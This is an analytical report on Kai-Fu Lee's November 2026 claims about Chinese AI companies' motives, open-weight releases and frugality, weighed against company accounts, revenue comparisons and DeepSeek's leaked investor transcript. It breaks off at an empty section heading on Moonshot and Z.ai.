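# Kai-Fu Lee's three myths about China's AI race: the claims and the evidence

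## Kai-Fu Lee and what he told Fortune

Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist, investor and entrepreneur who once ran Google's business in China and now heads 01.AI, a Chinese company that sells AI systems to businesses and governments. In November 2026 he told *Fortune* magazine that Americans hold three mistaken beliefs about China's AI companies. The first is that the companies' main goal is to beat the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The second is that a government plan led the companies to publish their models for anyone to use. The third is that US limits on chip sales are the main reason the companies build AI so cheaply.

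The dispute matters for policy. A common argument against pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development, is that if the United States slowed down, China would keep going and overtake it. The strength of that argument depends partly on what Chinese companies want, who directs them and what holds them back.

### Terms and companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed, so customers can use them over the internet but can't download them. Many Chinese companies publish open weights, which means they release a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Full open source would also include the training data and code, which developers often withhold. Lee, like many journalists, calls both "open source."

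Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run models. Since October 2022, US export controls have limited China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools. Washington tightened the controls in 2023 to stop Chinese companies from ordering Nvidia chips through overseas affiliates, and many companies then rented computing power in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Just after Lee spoke, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to supply Chinese clients with significant computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch*.

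Some further terms come from business and engineering:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips |
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | Current subscription and usage income, scaled up to a year |
| Token | The piece of text by which companies measure and price the use of a model |
| API | A paid service through which software sends requests to a model that someone else runs |
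| Distillation | Training a model on the answers of a stronger one |
| Government guidance fund | A Chinese state-sponsored investment fund that puts public money into chosen industries |
| Fast follower | A company that lets others pay for a breakthrough and then reproduces it cheaply |

Three of China's main AI developers are conglomerates with large older businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes Hunyuan. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the assistant Doubao. Doubao had 419 million monthly users in China in September 2026, according to *Глас от Пекин*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Guardian* essay.

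The others are younger and smaller. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, startled American AI companies in early 2025 with a capable model that it said had needed far less compute than theirs. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, still often called Zhipu, makes the GLM models; the Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) describes it as the first company in the world to list on a stock exchange with general-purpose AI models as its core business. MiniMax is also listed in Hong Kong. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, none of the four makes a profit, and they must keep releasing models to raise money.

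### The interview

Lee gave the interview to *Fortune Daily*, the magazine's show for business leaders, which published it in the week of 9 November 2026. The magazine's written account, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), followed on 13 November. It uses the word "myths" in the headline and "misconceptions" in the text.

Lee's first claim is that the "primary purpose" of Chinese companies is to make money, "not so much to win AGI or win the race." He compared present doubts about DeepSeek's finances with old doubts about the online retailer Pinduoduo, the delivery company Meituan and ByteDance, all of which became giants. He chose three survivors, so the comparison is weak evidence of any one AI company's odds. The claim is about companies and does not rule out ambition by the state. In a fuller interview, Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, Lee counted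 China among the countries that want their own model and a meaningful place in the technology race. He also said there that the great majority of Chinese companies are not trying to beat Anthropic or OpenAI, because they know they cannot spend $50 billion on training.

Lee's second claim is that market competition drove Chinese companies to open models, and he pointed especially to DeepSeek. He denied that the shift was part of an organised government effort against America. Chinese companies, he said, "are venture funded just like the American companies" and want to serve their investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez added that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, according to the data firm PitchBook, and that President Xi Jinping called that year for an "independent, controllable" Chinese base of AI software and hardware. These facts show that the state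 is active in the industry, but they don't show that officials told anyone to publish model weights, which is the narrower claim Lee denied.

Lee gave Capgemini a reason that is not in the *Fortune* article, saying that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". He likened them to a study group whose members build on what the others release, and American companies to solitary researchers who guard their results because each expects a Nobel Prize. This still explains sharing by competition, but it assumes that Chinese companies are in a weak position, since a company that led the field would have less reason to share.

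The third claim is that Chinese companies spend less on computing and turned to models that need less compute mainly because they are frugal, rather than because of export controls. Lee said they have different priorities from their American counterparts and are more frugal by nature. He also saw benefits in American spending, saying that large budgets attract the best researchers and give them enough compute to experiment.

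The word "main" matters here because Lee's third claim is one of degree. He also said in the interview that the chip restrictions had shaped the Chinese strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources, and at other times he has given scarcity a larger role. He told Capgemini that the controls are "a double-edged sword" and that people who are "constrained but motivated" innovate around the constraint. In 2024, when 01.AI still trained large models of its own, he explained how it economized by citing the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention, as Fortune (2024) reported.

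Alongside the three claims, Lee estimated that Chinese open-weight models are six to 12 months behind those of the biggest American companies. He had told Capgemini that the lag was six to nine months and that the Chinese models were 90 to 95 per cent as capable, for less than a tenth of the training cost. He also conceded to Fortune that one may reasonably doubt China's ability to make a breakthrough, since the United States is "way ahead on that". This is compatible with his estimate, because a company can reproduce known methods within months of their appearance and still discover few of them. A short lag therefore does not show who would find the next method first.

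### Career and forecasts

Lee has worked in both the United States and China. Born in Taiwan, he studied at Columbia and earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, then worked at Apple and Silicon Graphics. Microsoft sent him to Beijing in 1998 to set up a research division, and he led Google in China from 2005 to 2009, according to Sinica Podcast's *Kai-Fu Lee on artificial intelligence in China*. High (2018) notes in *Thoughts On The AI Superpowers From The Person Who Understands Them Best* that Google's share of the Chinese market rose from nine to 24 per cent in those years, a rare success for an American internet company there. In 2009 Lee founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm that says it manages over $3 billion and has backed more than 500 companies.

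Western readers know him best for *AI Superpowers* (2018), a book on the rivalry between China and Silicon Valley. Lee argued in it that AI had passed from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which the winners would be those who applied known techniques quickly and on a large scale, and that China was strong at this. In Sinica Podcast's *Kai-Fu Lee and the U.S.-China AI rivalry*, recorded when the book came out, he said that China had arguably caught up with the United States and might lead over the following five years. He also thought that the next breakthrough might be decades away.

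The breakthrough was already under way. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, changed the field within those five years, with American companies in the lead. The Wire China, looking back at the book, found that the world Lee foresaw had not come about and that most of the new activity had stayed in the United States. Lee has since explained to Capgemini that China's data advantage came from its huge number of app users, but language models learned mostly from the public internet, where English text was plentiful and good.

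The forecast about implementation is harder to judge. *Глас от Пекин* reports that 80 per cent of people in China use AI at least once a week, compared with 54 per cent in the United States. But the journal *Foreign Affairs* has argued that the United States is well ahead in using AI across its economy, according to a Russian summary, Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's. On this evidence, Lee was closer to right about consumers than about companies.

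His other forecasts lean the same way. In 2019 he predicted that AI could displace about 40 per cent of the world's jobs within 15 years. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he called that figure very conservative, because language models and agents had advanced faster than he expected. *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024) reports his warning in March 2024 that investors would soon turn against unprofitable AI companies. By July 2026 they had done so only in some cases. Zhipu's shares had risen more than sixfold since January, while MiniMax's had lost over 40 per cent, according to The Standard's *Lee Kai-fu's AI unicorn eyes HK IPO next year*.

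Lee has twice underestimated how fast the technology would advance. Those errors cast some doubt on another view he gave Capgemini, that the first company to reach AGI is unlikely to crush all the others. They matter less for his three claims, which mostly describe how companies behave, a subject he knows firsthand.

### 01.AI

Lee founded 01.AI in Beijing in May 2023 to build large language models. Within the year it was worth more than $1 billion, with Alibaba's cloud unit among its investors. According to 01.AI's *Company Overview*, Yi-Lightning, one of its Yi models, reached sixth place in the world and first in China on a public ranking in which users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Fortune reported that the company stockpiled Nvidia chips when it became clear that Washington was planning to ban exports of high-end ones, and that Alibaba supplied more.

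It then stopped, a change Lee attributes to DeepSeek, whose success altered the economics of training. Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* reports this explanation, along with his view that building models from scratch now makes sense only for a few companies with practically unlimited resources. According to 张 (2026), in *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？*, an article on a Hangzhou news site, the change began at the end of 2024, a little before DeepSeek became famous.

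01.AI now takes the open weights of DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, adapts them to a customer's needs and adds software that combines the customer's scattered data. One product, Boss AI, lets managers question that data directly. Most customers run the system on their own servers, and Lee calls the company China's Palantir, after the American data-analysis firm. These details come from 聯合新聞網's *李開復旗下零一萬物啟動上市前融資 力拚2027年赴港IPO*, a Taiwanese account of an interview Lee gave Bloomberg in July 2026. About half of the company's business is outside mainland China. Lee has ruled out selling in the United States, where he thinks buyers are too wary of Chinese software.

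He plans to list 01.AI in Hong Kong in 2027 and to raise money privately before that. In a speech for the company's third anniversary, which circulated online, he promised that 01.AI would become the first profitable Chinese company of the language-model era in some quarter of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *李開復旗下 零一萬物拚2027年上市*. He had already described it as close to profitability in 2024.

01.AI has also attracted public money. *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (智东西, 2026) reports that the company signed an agreement with the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district on 28 October 2026. *零一万物获杭州国资数亿元投资 总部将落地杭州* (赵, 2026) reports that city and district state investors are together putting in several hundred million yuan, and that 01.AI will move its headquarters to Hangzhou. Lee told 张 that no other city had produced a complete plan within a month, and that a company about to list needs a city that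 understands and supports it. Local governments are also customers, and 01.AI's *News* page lists a contract worth over 150 million yuan with a high-tech zone in Neijiang, Sichuan province.

### What Lee stands to gain

Each of the three claims would help Lee if people believed it. He is about to sell shares in his Chinese AI company, so he benefits if investors believe that Chinese companies always find a way to make money. The second claim could reassure foreign customers, since 01.AI builds on other companies' open weights and sells half of its work abroad. Lee believes American buyers already stay away, and other foreign buyers might too if they saw those weights as a tool of the Chinese government. The third claim could help because the US government might relax its chip controls if it concluded that they change little. That would benefit the companies whose models 01.AI uses and perhaps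 others in Sinovation's portfolio. Lee also has little to gain from describing Chinese AI as a state project, because he sits on the council that advises Hong Kong's chief executive and has just taken money from Hangzhou.

The Hangzhou investment is in tension with his remark about venture funding, which *Fortune* published two weeks after the deal became public. But it does not refute the second claim, because a city buying a stake in a business-software company, and getting its headquarters in return, is not the same as directing DeepSeek or Alibaba to give their models away.

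A person's stake in a claim is a reason to look for evidence from other people, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Lee's stake comes from the same work that taught him how these companies raise and spend money. He also told an American audience that the United States is way ahead on breakthroughs, although an investor in Chinese technology gains nothing by saying so. And he acted on his view of the business when he gave up frontier training, even though the Yi models had led some people to call 01.AI the Chinese OpenAI.

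If Lee is wrong, the more likely reason is that he generalises from his own choice. 01.AI was one of the start-ups that the Chinese press called the six tigers, and it left the race to build foundation models because of the cost. Four of the other five, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, faced the same costs and kept training foundation models.

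## Do Chinese AI companies make money?

Most Chinese AI companies don't make money yet. Their income from AI models is growing quickly, but Z.ai and MiniMax, the two model developers listed in Hong Kong, each lost more than twice their revenue in the first half of 2026. These losses may count against Lee's first claim, that profit comes before winning the race, depending on what he meant by saying that Chinese companies "are born to make money" in the interview Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

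The phrase could mean that a company exists to earn a profit, that it earns one now, or that it puts profit ahead of growth. Lee's argument depends on the first meaning. It also depends on profit mattering more to a company than AGI, so that the company would leave the race if racing stopped looking profitable, as 01.AI did. The argument can hold even if companies aren't profitable now or put growth first. Pinduoduo and Meituan, two of Lee's precedents, lost money for years to win customers, but they still cared about profit.

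This makes the claim hard to test with accounts alone. A company that trains an expensive model to sell it will report a loss, and so will one that trains it to reach AGI first. Some Chinese founders say they want AGI, which a balance sheet cannot confirm or refute. Lee made a similar point in defence of American companies in a Bloomberg interview, transcribed by the blogger mvark (2025) in *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*. He said that OpenAI's balance sheet looks bad, but that most of the spending is for future revenue. If OpenAI can lose heavily and still be seeking profit, so can Z.ai, but then the profit motive does not set Chinese companies apart from American ones. Accounts are more useful for judging whether selling models could be profitable and what the companies do when they need money.

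### Revenue

The fullest comparison is *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) by Rhodium Group, an American research firm. It concludes that Chinese AI companies are far behind their American peers in both revenue and profitability. iFeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports that Rhodium puts the ARR of seven Chinese developers at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. The seven are the six Chinese companies below and Kuaishou, a short-video company that makes the video generator Kling. Tencent and Baidu are not included.

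| Company | ARR (billion dollars) | Company's value as a multiple of ARR | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | – | – |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | – | – |
| Z.ai | 1.6 | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | 50 | – |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | – | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 163 | 45% |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34 | 39% |
| Anthropic | 65 | 21 | 65% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of serving customers, but not the cost of research, marketing and administration. The margins cover the first half of 2026 for Z.ai and MiniMax, July for DeepSeek and the first quarter for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure comes from Huxiu's *荣鼎报告审视中国AI融资* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Rhodium report.

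ARR makes a fast-growing company's sales look higher than they have been. *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Z.ai's ARR rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, and that the company told investors in mid-September it had reached $1.8 billion. But Z.ai's actual revenue for the first half of the year was only $142 million. It will collect $1.6 billion in a year only if customers keep buying at August's pace.

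The American figures should also be reduced, because OpenAI must give Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030 and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. If both American totals were cut by a fifth, they would still be almost eight times as large as the Chinese one.

Several Chinese developers are growing at least as fast as the American leaders, but from such a small base that the gap in dollars is widening. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. The $75 billion they added is seven times the Chinese total.

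### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

Listed companies must publish accounts, so Z.ai and MiniMax offer the clearest view of the business. These are their results for the first half of 2026:

| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | $117 million |
| Revenue growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin, and a year earlier | 26%, down from 50% | 18%, up from 12% |
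| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan | $297 million |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan | $293 million |

The Z.ai figures come from a Turkish report on its results, Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. The other figures come from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026).

Adjusted losses, which leave out certain paper losses, grew at both companies in the first half of 2026. Z.ai's was 12 per cent larger than a year earlier, and MiniMax's more than doubled. MiniMax lost more on this measure in those six months than in all of 2025, for which its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an adjusted loss of $251 million. Net losses fell by 12 per cent at Z.ai and 11 per cent at MiniMax, but that improvement is misleading because net losses include the paper losses. Before its listing in January,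 MiniMax had to count its investors' preferred shares as a debt, which grew whenever the company became more valuable, and the increase was recorded as a loss. This added $254 million to its net loss in the first half of 2025 and very little after the listing.

Research accounts for most of the losses. Z.ai spent 2.2 yuan on it for every yuan of revenue. The ratio had been higher, at 7.0 in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025, based on figures in Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026), which lists Z.ai under its legal name. At MiniMax the ratio fell from 4.1 to 2.5 in a year. The company attributes the rise in its research spending mainly to the cost of renting computing power for training. The falling ratios are consistent with a path to profit, although spending itself is still rising.

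Only part of the losses at MiniMax and Z.ai can be explained as investment, which is how Lee defends OpenAI's losses. Even with no research spending, MiniMax would have lost money on its operations in the first half of 2026, because its gross profit was $21 million and it spent $57 million on sales and administration. Z.ai was in the same position in 2025, with 297 million yuan of gross profit and 896 million yuan of selling and administrative costs. American companies also lose money, but less in proportion to their sales. OpenAI and Anthropic burn more than $30 billion a year, according to The Decoder, which is around 40 cents per dollar of revenue. Z.ai and MiniMax have adjusted losses of $2 to $2.50 per dollar of revenue. Cash burn and adjusted loss are different measures, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference.

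The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan research note in which analysts expect Z.ai to make an adjusted profit by 2028. But Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's analysts thought the 2026 loss might widen, because first-half revenue was about 30 per cent below forecasts and Z.ai was moving towards cloud sales, which have lower margins. Limited computing resources may explain part of the shortfall. Z.ai said they were slowing its shift to cloud sales and hurting its service at busy times.

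For now, shareholders are covering the losses. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough for a little over two years at its recent rate of loss. Fortune (2026) observed in April that investors didn't seem to mind the losses. Caixin Global (2026) explains that they are pricing AI companies on the chance that a few winners will become global infrastructure, and that revenue and coding ability have become the main measures of their value. This gives some support to Lee's first claim, since a company that depends on such investors has to keep showing them sales. Depending on investors also makes the companies fragile. By the end of August, Z.ai's shares had fallen about 60 per cent from their June peak. Logan Wright, who wrote the Rhodium report with Endeavour Tian, warned that Chinese labs will depend on a strong stock market, which has historically been hard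 to count on in China, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026).

### Why heavy use brings in little

Chinese AI companies have trouble making money even though their models are widely used. China's National Data Administration counted 140 trillion tokens a day across the country in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. Chinese models are also popular abroad. They process 46.4 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Anthropic processes only 14.8 per cent, but Exame reports that it collects more than half of customer spending there. Those shares imply that developers pay Anthropic nearly six times as much per token as they pay everyone else on average.

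Low prices are the obvious reason Chinese models bring in less revenue. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) reports estimates from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of what it costs to have a model complete a standard task. Most Chinese frontier models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 per task, and a few of the best cost between $0.50 and $1. OpenAI's most expensive GPT models cost $1 to $2, and Anthropic's top Claude models cost $2 to $4. The Chinese figures already include price increases that most Chinese developers made during 2026.

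A company can charge low prices without selling at a loss. DeepSeek reportedly keeps 83 per cent of its API revenue after direct costs, about the same share as Anthropic, while charging far less. Its margin for the company as a whole is only about 45 per cent, presumably because that figure includes the cost of serving people who use its chatbot for free. An efficient developer with paying customers can therefore profit from cheap models, but competition keeps most Chinese developers from charging more.

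The Standard reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices in the summer of 2026, while Huxiu describes a year of price rises. Both can be true, because a company may charge more for its best model and also release a cheaper one. DeepSeek raised its prices in August and began charging extra at peak hours. Z.ai released a low-cost model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the same month. Open weights add to the pressure on prices, since any cloud company can host a published model and charge less than its developer.

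Z.ai's gross margin halved in a year, but the price war may not be the cause, because the company also changed what it sells. It used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, and revenue from that work fell by a fifth. API and other cloud sales, for which Z.ai pays the computing costs, grew 28-fold to 86.5 per cent of revenue. This cloud business is less profitable than the old one, but 杨 (2026) reports in *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%* that its margin went from negative to positive.

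Consumers usually pay nothing. More than 200 million people use Doubao every day, but it brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly in commissions on purchases. That is less than 0.005 yuan per user. Huxiu compares this with Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, which takes in an estimated 1 billion yuan or more a day from advertising, about 250 times as much per user. When ByteDance tested Doubao subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan around May, the public's first question was whether the free version would get worse. At its present rate, Doubao would earn about $54 million a year, less than 2 per cent of ByteDance's $4 billion ARR. The rest must come from other AI services, probably in large part from businesses that use the models through ByteDance's cloud unit.

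ByteDance has a reason to accept this, since the big internet companies want people to start with their assistants when they shop or search. Caixin Global (2025) describes how ByteDance connected Doubao to online shopping. Rising costs pushed start-ups out of the competition over assistants and towards particular industries and model development.

Businesses in China are reluctant to pay too, and the companies that sell them software compete hard on price. Alibaba's cloud unit had a margin of 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Amazon's had 39 per cent and Google's 34 per cent. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, thinks the unit's margin could reach 20 per cent.

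Many companies have therefore gone abroad for paying customers. Moonshot has earned more than half its revenue from foreign users since late 2025, and in March 2026 foreign customers provided 75 per cent of Kling's ARR. Selling abroad has not been easy either. In August 2025 only four of the top 100 AI apps by ARR from private companies were Chinese, and they earned 1.23 per cent of the total, according to The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025).

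MiniMax's accounts complicate the idea that Chinese customers won't pay. Its mainland revenue for the half-year was only $46 million, but that was more than five times the figure a year earlier, while its foreign revenue roughly tripled. The share of its sales made outside mainland China fell from 72 per cent to 61 per cent. Demand at home can grow quickly when a product is good enough, and much of the new business came from companies and developers.

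Counting only what customers pay for models also misses income that AI helps generate elsewhere. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22 per cent to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, and the company said AI was partly responsible for better-targeted and better-priced advertisements. Rhodium's ARR total includes none of this revenue. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and charges for the computing power to run them. Huxiu judges that ByteDance cares more about its video generator Seedance than about its language models because Seedance contributes directly to Douyin's advertising and sales. That is good evidence for Lee's first claim, since a company intent on reaching AGI would be unlikely to rank its models by how directly they make money.

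This kind of income has limits, though. In 2025, about 57 per cent of the revenue of China's large cloud companies depended on domestic consumption, which is slowing. Profit at Alibaba's e-commerce group fell by 44 per cent in its 2026 financial year, mainly because of a price war with Meituan and the retailer JD. When Alibaba first reported its AI applications separately, they had lost 14 billion yuan in a quarter on revenue of 3 billion.

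### The comparison with Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance

The value of Lee's comparison depends on how these three companies escaped their losses.

Pinduoduo, an online marketplace, spent heavily on subsidies and marketing to draw in shoppers. The shoppers brought in merchants, who in turn attracted more shoppers. This is a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Merchants then paid to advertise to those shoppers. Once revenue grew much faster than marketing costs, Pinduoduo made its first full-year profit, in 2021.

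Meituan connects restaurants, couriers and diners, and it benefited from a similar effect within each city. More orders in a neighbourhood also shortened delivery trips, which lowered the cost of each delivery. The company added commissions, advertising and hotel bookings, and made its first full-year profit in 2019. It lost money again in 2021, when it expanded into grocery sales.

ByteDance is private and does not publish full accounts, so its finances are harder to trace, but it is clear enough that advertising is its main source of income. Each person who watches Douyin gives the company more data for choosing videos and another viewer for its ads, while showing one more video costs very little.

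A company that sells access to a model has much less of this. Its model doesn't become more useful to existing customers when new ones sign up. Developers can switch models easily, and services like OpenRouter make it easier still. The greatest difference is the cost of serving more customers. When Meituan lists another restaurant or Douyin shows another advertisement, most of the extra income is profit, but a model company has to pay for the computing power used in every answer. MiniMax's revenue grew by 283 per cent in a year, and its direct costs grew by 258 per cent. A model also goes out of date within months, so the company has to pay for training again, whereas Pinduoduo didn't have to rebuild its marketplace each year.

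Some of these disadvantages may shrink. DeepSeek's API margin shows that serving a model can be cheap, and MiniMax's margin rose as it used its computing power more efficiently. AI assistants could also carry advertising. Morgan Stanley expects consumer AI in China to bring in up to 294 billion yuan, about $44 billion, by 2030, iFeng reports. Most of that would probably go to companies that already have the users and advertisers, such as ByteDance and Tencent. Lee's comparison is therefore most convincing for ByteDance, which would be repeating its own success. It is least convincing for the start-ups, including DeepSeek, the company he was defending, which has relied largely on the trading profits of its founder's hedge fund.

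### AI as a utility or as an Android phone

In June 2026 the American investor Ray Dalio described the two countries almost the other way round, arguing that American companies chase profit while China treats AI as a utility. Utilities such as electricity are valuable to an economy because they are cheap and everybody has them, so on this view it would matter little whether the supplier earned much.

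China's low prices and free assistants fit Dalio's description, but the companies' conduct fits Lee's better. Most developers raised their prices in 2026, ByteDance tested subscriptions, and Moonshot has been negotiating for up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting its Kimi K3 model. These companies are trying to charge more, but competition and customers' reluctance to pay make that difficult. Dalio is also describing a country, while Lee is describing its companies. A government can want cheap AI for everyone while every company wants a profit, and fierce competition may then keep prices low at shareholders' expense.

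Lee's first claim is also in some tension with his own expectation that American companies will earn more from AI and Chinese companies will win more users. In a Bloomberg interview summarised in CFi's *李开复重磅发声* (2026), he compared OpenAI and Anthropic with Apple, which made the best phone but kept it closed and expensive. He said Chinese companies are more like Google with its Android phone software, because they make something almost as good, sell it cheaply and take a larger share of the market. He expects Chinese AI to be the Android for people in developing countries who can't afford an iPhone. He said Chinese companies offer the best quality of six months ago at a third of the price.

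Chinese companies can want profit and still expect to earn less than their rivals. But that forecast weakens Lee's advice never to doubt the Chinese ability to find a way to make money, because a company can win users without earning much from them. Google could give Android away because it made money from search advertising on the phones, while many of the companies that built Android phones earned very little. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each have a business that can support their AI models in the same way. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot have to make their money from the models themselves, and investors value Z.ai at 46 times its annual revenue and Moonshot at 50 times in the hope that they will.

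## Are Chinese companies trying to build AGI first?

Several leading Chinese AI companies want to build AGI, but there is little evidence that they expect to build it before the Americans do. Most of them also hope to make money from it. DeepSeek fits Lee's argument least well, because its founder reportedly puts AGI ahead of profit.

### The belief Lee rejects

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance the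 greatest risk of AI. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the experts interviewed by Thompson (2026), says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it would all be over if the United States lost AI to China.

An essay copied on the website Personal Learnings describes Washington's thinking as a "race to the bomb" logic. On this view, AI may soon become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one. The first country to reach that point could pull ahead so fast that the balance of power would collapse. The essay adds that Beijing does not seem to care about such a race.

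These American statements are mainly about what would happen if China won, and they are not evidence that anyone in China is trying to reach AGI first. Wang and Andreessen were writing about AI in general rather than AGI. The statements also describe China as a single competitor, while Lee's first claim is only about companies.

### Lee's argument

Lee's claim combines several ideas, some of which could be true without the others. A company may want AGI without minding who builds it first, perhaps because it expects a cheap version six months later to sell just as well. Another may want to be first because it expects the first AGI to earn a fortune. Both are consistent with the idea that Chinese companies are in business to make money, whereas a company that gave up profit for the sake of AGI would contradict it.

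Lee argues that Chinese AI companies won't race to AGI because they exist to make money for their investors. He assumes that racing is a poor way to do that, since the companies can't afford American training budgets and can sell something nearly as good for less.

The premise about investors is plausible for most of the companies, though DeepSeek is the main doubtful case. The assumption about racing is weaker because it depends on a company's budget and its leaders' beliefs about AGI, both of which can change. Investors may also reward a company for pursuing AGI, in which case wanting to serve them would lead it to join the race.

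### DeepSeek

DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng met potential investors for nearly four hours in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026).

In the version published by iFeng, Liang told the investors that AGI was DeepSeek's only main line of work, and that the company gave up other things to improve its chances of reaching it. He said he wanted to earn no more than a reasonable profit. DeepSeek had always sold its models, he said, but sales were not the goal, and the company was still very far from turning fully to business. 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that he described products as interim results on the way to AGI.

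He also laid out a sequence of stages. In 2025, DeepSeek worked on models that reason step by step, and in 2026 on agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The next stage is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as an employee does. After that, models would help researchers build better models, and robots would come last.

Liang's remarks are more credible than a routine statement of ambition because he told investors he would not try to maximise profit, when founders usually promise growth. But the remarks may also have helped him raise money. DeepSeek was seeking outside investment for the first time, and soon raised it at a valuation of about $52 billion, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Its sales could hardly justify that price, so a convincing plan for AGI may have appealed to investors more than a sales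 forecast. Talk of AGI also helps DeepSeek recruit and keep researchers. Liang said a stable team was the one thing on which he could not compromise, and researchers who want to work on AGI have less reason to leave a company that works on little else.

DeepSeek's conduct fits Liang's words. By his account, a very small team keeps the paid service running, with almost no customer support and no sales staff. The company has stayed out of video generation, 3D and world models, which predict how an action will change the surroundings. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian, reports that in 2025 Liang counted multimodality, the handling of images and sound as well as text, among DeepSeek's three bets on AGI. By May 2026 he thought it important for products and ordinary users but no longer part of the main path to AGI. A company that put profit first would probably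 not have downgraded a feature that users care about.

DeepSeek's pricing is harder to interpret. Liang said the company had cut the price of its V4 model to a quarter of the original, and that employees cheered in the company chat. The price rise in August may have been a move towards profit, but DeepSeek is short of compute, and charging more at busy hours is also a way to ration it.

The transcript is weaker evidence that DeepSeek wants to be first. Liang said he hoped to cut the American lead to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the compute, which is an ambition to follow closely. When he listed what would decide the competition between frontier models, he put cost before time. But he also said that only a lack of compute kept DeepSeek's models from being larger, and that he still believed larger models would be better. He may not be aiming for first because DeepSeek doesn't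 yet have enough compute.

If the transcript is genuine, it contradicts Lee's statement that making money is the primary purpose, at least for the company Lee was defending. It is consistent with his statement that Chinese companies are not trying to win the race. It does not show how firm Liang's priorities are, because DeepSeek has been able to rely on a hedge fund's profits and then on new investors, and nobody has yet seen what he would give up if the money ran out.

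### Moonshot and Z.ai

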